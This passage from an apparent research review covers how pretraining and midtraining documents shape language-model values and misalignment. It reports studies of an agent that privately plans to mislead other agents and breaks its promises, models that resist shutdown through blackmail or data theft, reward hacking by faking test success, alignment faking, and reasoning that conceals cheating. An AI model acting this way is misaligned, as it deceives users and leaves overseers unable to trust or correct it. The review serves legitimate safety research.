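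This is fairly good evidence that text about self-interest and text about exploitation have different effects. But the self-advancement documents describe self-interested people more favorably than much other writing does, because they specify that users stay within the rules and respect other people's rights. In an economics textbook, a self-interested player breaks a promise whenever doing so is to their advantage, and none of the four kinds of document described such people. All the documents are reports about AI users, so their effects are only indirect evidence about the effects of sales pages or contracts. The documents may also have contained little that was new to the models. When Kumar and colleagues asked five leading models why people use AI, all five gave the largest share to legitimate self-advancement.

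### Money sent to people and to a machine

The team compared the helping, exploitation and original models in the rest of the main behavioural tests. In the trust game, a model starts with $10 and sends any whole-dollar amount of it to another player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. For example, if the model sends $4 and the other player returns $5 of the $12 received, the model ends with $11 and the other player with $7. The model profits from sending money only if the other player returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

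The researchers varied who the other player was and how generously that player had treated earlier partners. In some rounds, a random device with the same record set the amount returned, and the other player still received the rest. The table shows the average amount sent after a record of ten exchanges.

| Who or what decides the return | Record | Original ($) | Helping ($) | Exploitation ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
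| A person | Generous | 6.21 | 8.6 | 7.26 |
| An AI user | Generous | 5.99 | 8.6 | 3.66 |
| A random device | Generous | 5.13 | 8.9 | 8.98 |
| A person | Exploitative | 3.93 | 4.3 | 0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | 3.64 | 5.4 | 7.19 |

The exploitation model sent $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 when a device had the same record. Self-interest can't explain this difference, because if the record predicts the next exchange, the device is as bad a bet as the person, and a player who cared only about money would send nothing to either. An aversion to somebody else getting the money doesn't seem to explain it either, since the other player kept what the device withheld. The model avoided depending on a person's decision. In OLMo the gap was smaller, at $1.5 for the person and $3.5 for the device, and the helping version of OLMo sent more to the device, $6.5.

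The helping model has the opposite problem. It sent $4.3 to someone who had exploited ten partners in a row. The original model was nearly as trusting, so the documents mostly preserved an existing weakness. Oddly, the helping model sent nothing after only three exploitative exchanges, so more evidence against a person made it more generous, which is hard to justify.

The results with strangers only partly fit Frank and colleagues' argument. The exploitation model sent strangers less than the helping model did, as the argument predicts. But it sent more than the original model, $3.47 against $1.54, even though it expected a loss from sending all $10 (getting $9.73 back) and the original expected a profit (getting $11.30 back). The exploitation version of OLMo also sent less than the helping version, $1.1 against $3.4, yet it expected slightly more back. The documents changed both what models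 expected of people and how they treated people, but the expectations don't seem to have produced the behaviour.

### One exploitative agent in a shared fishery

The trust game involves a single decision, so Kumar and colleagues also used a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) in which agents interact repeatedly. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each has instructions to maximise its own long-term income. Every month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again by the next month. The aim is to sustain the fishing for twelve months.

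| Group | Lasted 12 months | Average months | Average catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 113 |
| Five helping | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 82 |
| Five exploitation | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Four original, one helping | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 109 |
| Four original, one exploitation | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 34 |

All 15 groups with a single exploitation agent ended early, while 14 of the 15 groups with a single helping agent survived. In the first month the exploitation agent caught 23.3 tons on average and the others caught 10 each. That left about 37 tons in the lake, which grew to 73. To keep the lake full, the other four would have had to catch less than 7 tons each. In all 15 runs the exploitation agent's first private plan included misleading the others, and it later exceeded its promised limit in 82 per cent of the months that followed a promise.

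The original agents were not very good at defending themselves. In one run, the exploitation agent took 25 tons in the first month, apologised when challenged and suggested a limit of 15 tons each. The others agreed, although the lake by then held 70 tons and the sustainable catch was only 7 tons each. The next month the four original agents took 46 tons between them, already too much, and the exploitation agent took the remaining 24. It had planned to break the limit but told the others that it had miscalculated. *Cooperate or Collapse* and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) both describe a possible remedy for the bad arithmetic, in which each agent is reminded, before choosing a catch, how much everyone can take before the stock shrinks. This might have stopped the group from setting the limit too high, but not stopped an agent from deliberately breaking it.

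The deceiver in that run exploited the others but ended with only 49 tons, less than half the average catch in a group of original agents. As *Cooperate or Collapse* points out, even a purely selfish agent has to limit its catch if it thinks about the long term. The original agents were told to maximise their own income and still cooperated in every run, so self-interest alone evidently doesn't ruin the fishery. Kumar and colleagues did not run the self-advancement model in the fishery, which would have been the best test of whether reading about self-interest makes a model greedier.

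All-helping groups lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, while the original model lasted in every run. This counts against the idea that training on kind descriptions of people makes models cooperate. One explanation is that the original already cooperated perfectly, so further training could only make it worse. Fine-tuning on documents had also damaged the models' ability to do the task. Some answered in the style of an article or in the wrong format, and a short round of reinforcement learning, which the original also received, reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. The helping groups did much better than the other kind of trained group, which is a fairer comparison.

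In OLMo, which had no such repair, even that advantage disappeared. All 15 helping groups collapsed, and only 7 of the 15 groups with a single helping agent survived, while the original model lasted the year in three of five runs. As in Qwen, none of the 15 groups with a single exploitation agent survived.

### Distrust or bad character

The exploitation model seems to have learned that exploitation is normal and adopted the behaviour itself. A model trained on documents saying that most people are exploiters might take too many fish only because it expects the others to do so, but that would not explain its results on other tests. It gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, scoring 0.27 against 0.03 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full assistance), and it gave still more if the user had a history of exploiting people. On a test of dark personality traits, it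 chose the manipulative option 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the original. A judging model rated its answers to eight open questions at 23 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 84 for the original.

The persona account would explain this as a shift towards a different character. The internal difference between the exploitation and helping models does line up with roles such as saboteur, spy and hacker. But when the team steered models along the combined direction for these roles and traits, the amount the models sent in the trust game changed by at most nine cents, so the resemblance to these roles may not be the cause of the models' behaviour.

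Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the exploitation documents had their effect because they described badly behaved AI, since an assistant that helps someone deceive is itself behaving badly. They wrote a new set that left out descriptions of how assistants behave, though a few remained. A single agent trained on this set still ended all 15 groups early. The effect was weaker in the trust game, where a person with an exploitative record received $2.09 instead of $0.08.

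The team also trained a model on the stories about misaligned AI from *Alignment Pretraining*. That model rarely endorsed the claims about exploitative users, and 5 of the 15 groups that included one such agent lasted the year. Its private notes never included a plan to mislead and nearly always described its own catch as cooperative. However, its alignment rating was 85, about the same as the original model's, so the stories had hardly made it misaligned by that measure. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a model would do if the stories had affected it more strongly.

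Another possible cause is gloom. To test it, the researchers trained a model on sad stories in which nobody was to blame, such as one about a frost that destroys an orchard's blossom. This model sent strangers less money than the original did, $2.5 against $3.5 on an earlier version of the test, so a gloomy tone may reduce generosity a little. But it was no more inclined than the original to see bad intent in harmless requests, and it described users in terms of manipulation only 4 per cent of the time. (It was no use in the fishery, where it answered questions about its catch with long tales of misfortune, often without giving a number.)

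A small amount of text changed which claims about people the model endorsed. When exploitation documents made up 1 per cent of the training tokens and ordinary web text the rest, the model endorsed the documents' claims 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on web text alone. That 1 per cent consisted of about 130 different documents, each repeated roughly three times. The web text probably contained little about the motives of AI users, so it would have offered few competing accounts, and a claim about human nature in general might need a larger share. The effect on behaviour at the 1 per cent share is less clear. The model sent strangers $4.38, more than the $3.51 it sent after training on exploitation documents alone, but the researchers did not test it in the fishery.

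## Teaching a model to follow a charter or to maximise profit

An example of good conduct rarely shows the motive behind it. A shop assistant who recommends the cheapest kettle may care about the customer's budget or may want to clear old stock, and a language model trained on many such recommendations could learn either motive. If training the model on documents beforehand can determine which motive it learns, developers could explain a value in those documents and use examples only to show how it applies in practice. A company could use the same method to train its model to pursue profit.

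### Reasons for liking cream cheese

The most hopeful evidence comes from Model Spec Midtraining, a method that a team led by Chloe Li developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* explains that the team first trained a model on synthetic memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies that discussed the spec, then fine-tuned it on examples of the intended behaviour.

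In one experiment, the team fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured pro-American policy positions, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. The documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because mentioning both in the same document wasn't enough.

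The main safety test used scenarios in which an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could resist through blackmail, espionage or stealing data. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B and from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B. Training on the examples without the documents reduced it to 14 per cent in Qwen3 and 48 per cent in Qwen2.5, so adding the documents lowered the rate by a further 7 percentage points in Qwen3 and 43 in Qwen2.5.

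Specs that explained the values behind their rules also worked better than bare lists of rules. Models given only the rules sometimes misused them, for instance by arguing that a rule against irreversible actions prohibited their own deletion.

The researchers behind *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated both experiments. They tested the released models again and found similar falls in harmful actions, from 51 to 11 per cent and from 67 to 3 per cent. The cheese result held up less well. They rebuilt that experiment on six models and checked whether documents and examples did more together than separately. If T is the strength of a trait, such as pro-American opinion, this requires

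[T(documents + examples) − T(examples only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)] > 0.

If the American documents raise pro-American answers by ten points whether or not the model is also trained on the cheese examples, the expression is zero, and the model has learned the opinions from the documents alone. Of the twelve combinations of a model and a value, six gave a clearly positive result, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. The effect looks small and unreliable in models of this size, but these results are not a refutation, because the researchers had to reconstruct some unreleased data and trained each version only once.

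### Two ways to choose a crew

For their main experiment, the same researchers invented a sea-trading world in which AI clerks assign voyages to crews. Some clerks follow a charter, under which a crew qualifies if its skill at least matches the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further criteria break ties. Cost appears nowhere in the charter. Other clerks maximise profit by accepting the lowest quote, since the payment for each voyage is fixed.

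The two motives often lead to the same choice. In one of the training examples, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest, with skill 5, charges a fee of 40 coins, plus 20 coins per sailor per day and 65 for its knowledge of tides, for a total of 40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405 coins. The next cheapest crew would cost 510, and none of the other four crews has a skill above 3. A clerk following either motive would choose Kest, so the example teaches a model what to answer without showing it which motive to follow.

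The researchers trained three copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights: one on documents about charter clerks, one on documents about profit-maximising clerks, and one on unrelated text. The invented documents included manuals, audits, newspaper articles and oral histories. After ordinary instruction training, every copy learned from 8,192 examples like the one about Kest. The researchers then tested the copies on voyages where the motives conflicted. On average, the charter's choice of crew for these voyages cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

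In further versions, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with examples in which the motives conflicted and the answer followed one of them. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of test choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that maximised profit. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Model | Documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
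|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75 / 20 | 5 / 93 | 91 / 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Unrelated | 43 / 47 | 10 / 86 | 85 / 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Profit | 12 / 84 | 3 / 96 | 78 / 17 |

When every example fitted both motives, the documents determined which motive the model followed. GLM followed the charter in 90 per cent of its choices after training on charter documents, and maximised profit in 92 per cent after training on profit documents. But when 2 per cent of the examples favoured the other motive, these figures fell to 13 and 46 per cent respectively.

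Only the 164 unambiguous examples contain evidence about which motive is right. A model that keeps to the charter gets those 164 wrong, while a model that switches to profit gets all 8,192 examples right, so the charter model was correct to infer from its examples that it should switch.

Developers may not intend all the lessons in their examples. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records, for instance, will probably include a few cases where staff ignored the rules to save money. More midtraining gave little protection against such examples. With a billion tokens of midtraining instead of 190 million, GLM still followed the charter only 17 per cent of the time after fine-tuning with 2 per cent profit examples. It had also become sensitive to price, choosing the charter's crew less often the more that crew cost.

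Training on the documents protected more against bad examples in the shutdown scenarios. When 2 per cent of the examples showed bad behaviour, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31 per cent of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 65 per cent if it hadn't. At 20 per cent bad examples, even the model trained on the documents returned to 67 per cent, its rate before any of this training.

### Why profit held on better in one model

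The GLM figures are weak evidence that a preference for profit is harder to remove than a preference for fairness. Each comes from a single training run, and the difference nearly disappears in Gemma 3 27B, where charter choices fell by 70 percentage points and profit choices by 67.

The profit rule is also simpler. A clerk following it adds up each quote and takes the lowest, whereas the charter has three tests and four tie-breakers in a fixed order. A few examples might therefore convey the profit rule more completely. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though. GLM trained on unrelated text went from 37 to 77 per cent charter choices after only 164 charter examples, so it evidently learned much of the charter, or something close to it.

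Pretraining data also includes text about low prices, while nobody had written about this charter before the experiment. The researchers set the prices so that models without either kind of document would choose roughly evenly, but this balances the initial preferences without making them equally firm. A better comparison would use a fairness rule as simple as the profit rule, such as always choosing the crew with the fewest voyages that year, and repeat the training several times.

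The charter is also a poor stand-in for care. Its rules for sharing out work are fairly egalitarian, but its documents mainly praise exact obedience, and one warns clerks against considering a crew's preferences about rest. The profit-maximising clerks, meanwhile, don't cheat anyone. The experiment provides good evidence that documents and examples can instil either motive, but little evidence about whether commercial text makes a model ruthless.

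### What the altered model professed

The charter model that had switched to profit still answered questions much like the version that followed the charter. It did about as well in a quiz on the clauses, and it listed a similar number of the criteria when asked how it would pick a crew. The researchers also asked about ordinary business decisions, such as whether to give an order to the supplier owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. Both versions chose the rule over the profit about equally often, though in actual assignments the switched model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time and the other version 90 per cent.

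Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, and several studies have found a gap between stated and revealed preferences. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten leading models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as benevolence, achievement and tradition. Both groups then chose between actions in everyday situations based on Reddit posts. The correlation between their stated values and the values behind their choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be a perfect match.

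Models are thus only slightly less consistent than people by this measure. Part of the gap may come from the test itself. On average, people and models favoured almost exactly the same values in the situations (a correlation of 0.99), which suggests that the situations strongly influenced which action looked sensible. The charter experiment avoids this problem because it gives the same assignments to two models whose professed values are nearly identical.

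Asking a model to think first may not help. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which used 4,941 scenarios, the gap persisted even when models reasoned explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. Ordinary evaluations can also miss more serious problems. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was trained on tasks where it could cheat and seemed well behaved unless a reward was in view.

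### Rules that no example showed

A developer can't give a model examples of every situation, so documents would be most useful if they led the model to apply a value in cases the examples don't cover. The sea-trading study tested this with two of the charter's seven clauses, the weekly limit on voyages and one of the tie-breakers. The documents explained both clauses. The examples in this test all followed the charter, but none of them depended on either clause.

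The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. For the other two clauses, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, which is a real improvement but still far from reliable.

Some of that improvement came from worked cases in the documents. About half of the documents worked through a particular assignment, and the rest discussed the charter in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with more general discussion, the improvement shrank. In the original test with ambiguous examples, charter documents raised a smaller Gemma model's charter choices from 22 to 65 per cent if they included worked cases, but only to 37 per cent if they didn't. Explaining a value seems to work much better when the text also shows somebody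 acting on it.

The researchers found even weaker transfer with an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons. Fine-tuning models on examples of some of its rules made them follow the other rules less often than before. The models still solved more of the programming problems, because they found ways around the rules they hadn't practised.

### Teaching Claude the reasons for its values

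Anthropic has had more success combining reasons with examples. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments on how best to teach these values and behaviour.

The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions 22 per cent of the time in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with an instruction encouraging the model to consider its ethics, and removed the instruction before training. These answers showed the same good conduct but contained more reasoning about why it was right. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about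 3 per cent.

In an even more efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant answered carefully and in line with the constitution. The AI itself never faced temptation in these conversations. Three million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. But when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the quality of the answers, and very little from the advice format alone.

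Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of well-behaved AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models still professed different values when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, as did the later Claude Opus 4.5. These models may have learned facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character.

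The company was testing its own models, and the tests don't isolate the effect of giving reasons, since the better answers were also more thoughtful and more explicit about honesty. Even so, this is the strongest case for explaining values to a model, because the improvement was large and carried over from advice to action. It supports using explanations and demonstrations together, the combination that Kutasov and colleagues also found most effective.

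### Rewards after reading

Whether the effect of documents survives reinforcement learning seems to depend on what the reward favours. In the sea-trading world, the researchers had a newer Gemma model write its own answers and rewarded it for naming the right crew. They used only ambiguous voyages, where a charter clerk and a profit-maximising clerk would earn the same reward. When answering without visible reasoning, models trained on charter documents and those trained on unrelated text both ended up choosing the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases, and the charter documents made a difference of only about 8 percentage points.

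These results do not show that reinforcement learning creates greed, because no reward was given for profit as such and the researchers didn't run the comparison with profit documents. The model given unrelated text had also favoured profit after ordinary fine-tuning, choosing the cheapest crew 71 per cent of the time. When a reward can't distinguish two motives, training may simply leave a model with whichever is easier for it. When the models reasoned in writing, the charter documents still had a modest effect, though reinforcement learning slightly reduced it. Some models quoted the charter to narrow down the crews and then chose the cheapest anyway.

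OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar loss of influence in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* about AIs that behave well and another on those about AIs that behave badly, then gave both reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. The two versions still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. In tests where they worked as agents, they scored about the same on average as a model trained on neither set.

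Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning and even grew. Its rewards in that experiment favoured harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI had left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The documents also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but like the sea-trading results, it suggests that the effects of documents last best when later training encourages the same behaviour. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that the paper found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when models had to resist active pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

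Existing associations can also prevent the documents from having their intended effect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that described cheating on training tasks as acceptable. They hoped this would keep a model that later learned to cheat from misbehaving more generally. The models did speak favourably of cheating, but they still misbehaved widely once they had learned to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably steer later learning when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they must override an old one. An invented charter is therefore relatively easy to teach, whereas honesty and profit already have many associations in ordinary text.

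One way around this is to use a word that has no associations yet. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents in which the token marked a setting where an AI may behave badly. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token present. When the token was absent, a model with 120 billion weights gave risky advice in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 49 per cent for a model without this preparation. Results were not reliable in a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Simply telling the model during fine-tuning that the developers wanted harmful advice worked at least as well.

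## How narrow training changes behaviour in unrelated situations

O'Brien and colleagues chose risky advice for their experiment because a model trained on it also starts to misbehave in conversations about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and the argument about markets depends on something like it. A model that a company rewards for closing sales will become ruthless in general only if that training also changes how it behaves in other situations.

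### Insecure code and the teaching version

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what its one wish would be. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment.

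On the eight main questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original almost never did. Its answers included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity, although its training examples contained only code.

In one of the study's controls, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version, like those trained on secure code, gave almost no misaligned answers. The flaws alone therefore don't explain the effect, and it seems to matter whether the assistant is betraying the user.

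That control was slightly less clean than it first looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found that the model still behaved well when they asked the questions in the usual way. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

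### Risky financial advice

The closest thing to a commercial example in this research is a dataset by Turner and colleagues (2025), in which the assistant gives subtly reckless answers to users' ordinary questions about money. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) lists typical recommendations in such data, such as putting an emergency fund into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate.

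How far the effect spreads depends heavily on the model. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a small Qwen model trained on an equal mix of risky financial advice and ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18 per cent of the time (±8 points). The same training had no significant effect on a Gemma model of similar size. Bad medical advice and reckless sports advice had no significant effect on either model. The effect spread further in O'Brien and colleagues' 120-billion-parameter model, which they trained on all three kinds of advice without any protection. It showed misaligned behaviour at an average rate of 41 per cent across six tests unrelated to the advice.

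*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a set of questions that measure something close to greed. The questions offered the model more resources, access or autonomy than its task required, and only declining counted as aligned. Training on harmful medical or financial advice made models more self-interested by this measure, with a far larger shift than training on correct advice produced.

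Training can affect a model more than its answers show. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked as good as those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. A company that turns off reasoning to save money could expose a problem that its tests had missed.

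The subject of money doesn't seem to be the cause, since Kaplan found much less change after training on correct advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also trained GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including personal finance. In every field, training on incorrect advice caused broad misalignment and training on correct advice did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than blatant ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

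These results suggest that a bank could train an assistant on its honest advice with little risk of this kind. Training it on records of staff talking customers into unsuitable products would be riskier. But the adviser in the experimental data has nothing to sell and earns no commission, so the examples demonstrate bad service more than the pursuit of profit.

### Cheating on programming tests

A commercial objective is a reward, so evidence from reinforcement learning is more relevant than evidence from fine-tuning on examples. Rewards have loopholes, and earning a reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when it reward hacks.

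The researchers first gave a model knowledge of a few shortcuts, either through synthetic documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, where those shortcuts worked. One shortcut was to exit the program before any test had run, using a code that signals success. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on six tests of other conduct. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged research on AI safety. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model look well behaved in conversation, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent.

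Changing the instructions prevented most of this. During training, the researchers told the model that taking the shortcut was acceptable, for instance because it helped them find flaws in their tests. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other bad conduct. This method, called inoculation prompting, works much like the teaching version of the insecure code, since the assistant does the same thing with permission.

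Outside researchers have reproduced parts of the result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the shortcuts, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. One run of the smallest model had one of the highest overall rates of misconduct, at 12.8 per cent, but gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions only 2.5 per cent of the time.

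Most of that model's misconduct came from one test with a commercial setting. The model plays a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. In 65 per cent of cases, it framed its colleague by fabricating a violation.

In the replication, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point (the β term in the reinforcement learning formula) had an unexpected effect. With β at 0.02, a 32-billion-weight Olmo model still learned to cheat. Compared with the same model trained without the penalty, it misbehaved less in other situations, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, so a developer who relied on that reasoning would have missed much of the cheating.

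Evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, though they consider the result inconclusive because the rates were low and uncertain. Jose and Stastny found a benefit in Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general, but models that had permission to cheat ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to cheat.

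When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, however, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. If the same holds for commercial rewards, a model that learns to exploit a sales target may become less honest with its supervisors without becoming hostile to people in general.

### What kind of assistant would do this?

The leading explanation follows from the persona account. An assistant that secretly gives users flawed code is probably malicious, so training a model on such examples makes it more likely to act like a malicious character in other ways too. The same code is not evidence of malice if the user asked for the flaws.

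Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that each tend to respond to something recognisable. They searched 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One that they named "toxic persona" had the strongest influence. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to give wrong answers, and the model sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy persona". A reward is only a number and contains no villainous text to copy, so the model must already have had something like this character.

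Experiments without any training support the same conclusion. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes putting eight pieces of risky financial advice into a model's prompt and then asking it unrelated questions. Of the answers that could be scored, 32.4 per cent were misaligned when the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, compared with 0.7 per cent when it appeared as documents. The advice was identical, so the difference must come from who seemed to be giving it.

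A competing view, which Kaplan shares, is that fine-tuning merely wears away earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the full explanation. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version.

Perhaps the models have simply become worse at answering questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this by training eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measuring their abilities separately from their conduct. For each of eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, they calculated

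shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral's ability scores fell by nearly 7 percentage points, which may explain part of its high figure. But Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much ability and had a shift of only 0.217, so loss of ability can't be the whole story. (The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may reflect the training method, which left a large part of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.)

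The same study makes it less plausible that narrow training evokes a single "evil character". Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. In 68 per cent of these pairs, the shift for at least one kind of misconduct differed by more than 0.2. Training on bad advice may well evoke a different character from training on insecure code, and a model that lies to users isn't necessarily disposed to harm them.

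### Predicting where the misconduct appears

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain the spread by similarity to the training data and reject the language of characters. They recorded the original model's internal activity for each test question and measured its distance from the average for the training questions. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting bad advice as code and insecure code as advice cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. When they prompted an ordinary model to act evil, its answers showed no consistent relation to distance.

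Similarity clearly matters, but Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation, which therefore exaggerates how well similarity predicts any one answer. Their account is also better at predicting where misconduct will appear than what form it will take. Similarity to programming questions doesn't explain why training on flawed code leads a model to praise Nazis. The two accounts explain the results best together, with the model learning to play a bad character in situations that resemble its training.

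Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. With 20 per cent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent good conversations. The model behaved well in ordinary conversation, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked for replies formatted as Python code.

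Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 was trained to write insecure code while instructed that it was a malicious assistant, and it later misbehaved when told only to be direct and honest. In a separate test, researchers trained the model on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, which is closer to reinforcement learning. This reduced the share of misaligned answers that the original training instruction could still trigger from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent.

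If a company trains a model on sales records that include a few dishonest conversations, the model may therefore misbehave only in conversations that resemble sales. That is better than misbehaviour in all situations, but a standard safety test would probably miss it.

It is uncertain how easily a misaligned model recovers. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 good examples to suppress the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports equally quick recoveries at first, but attributes most of the speed to good and bad answers differing in length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that even with 10,000 good examples, models still gave misaligned answers to about 0.4 per cent of questions in the code format.

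### Traits hidden in numbers

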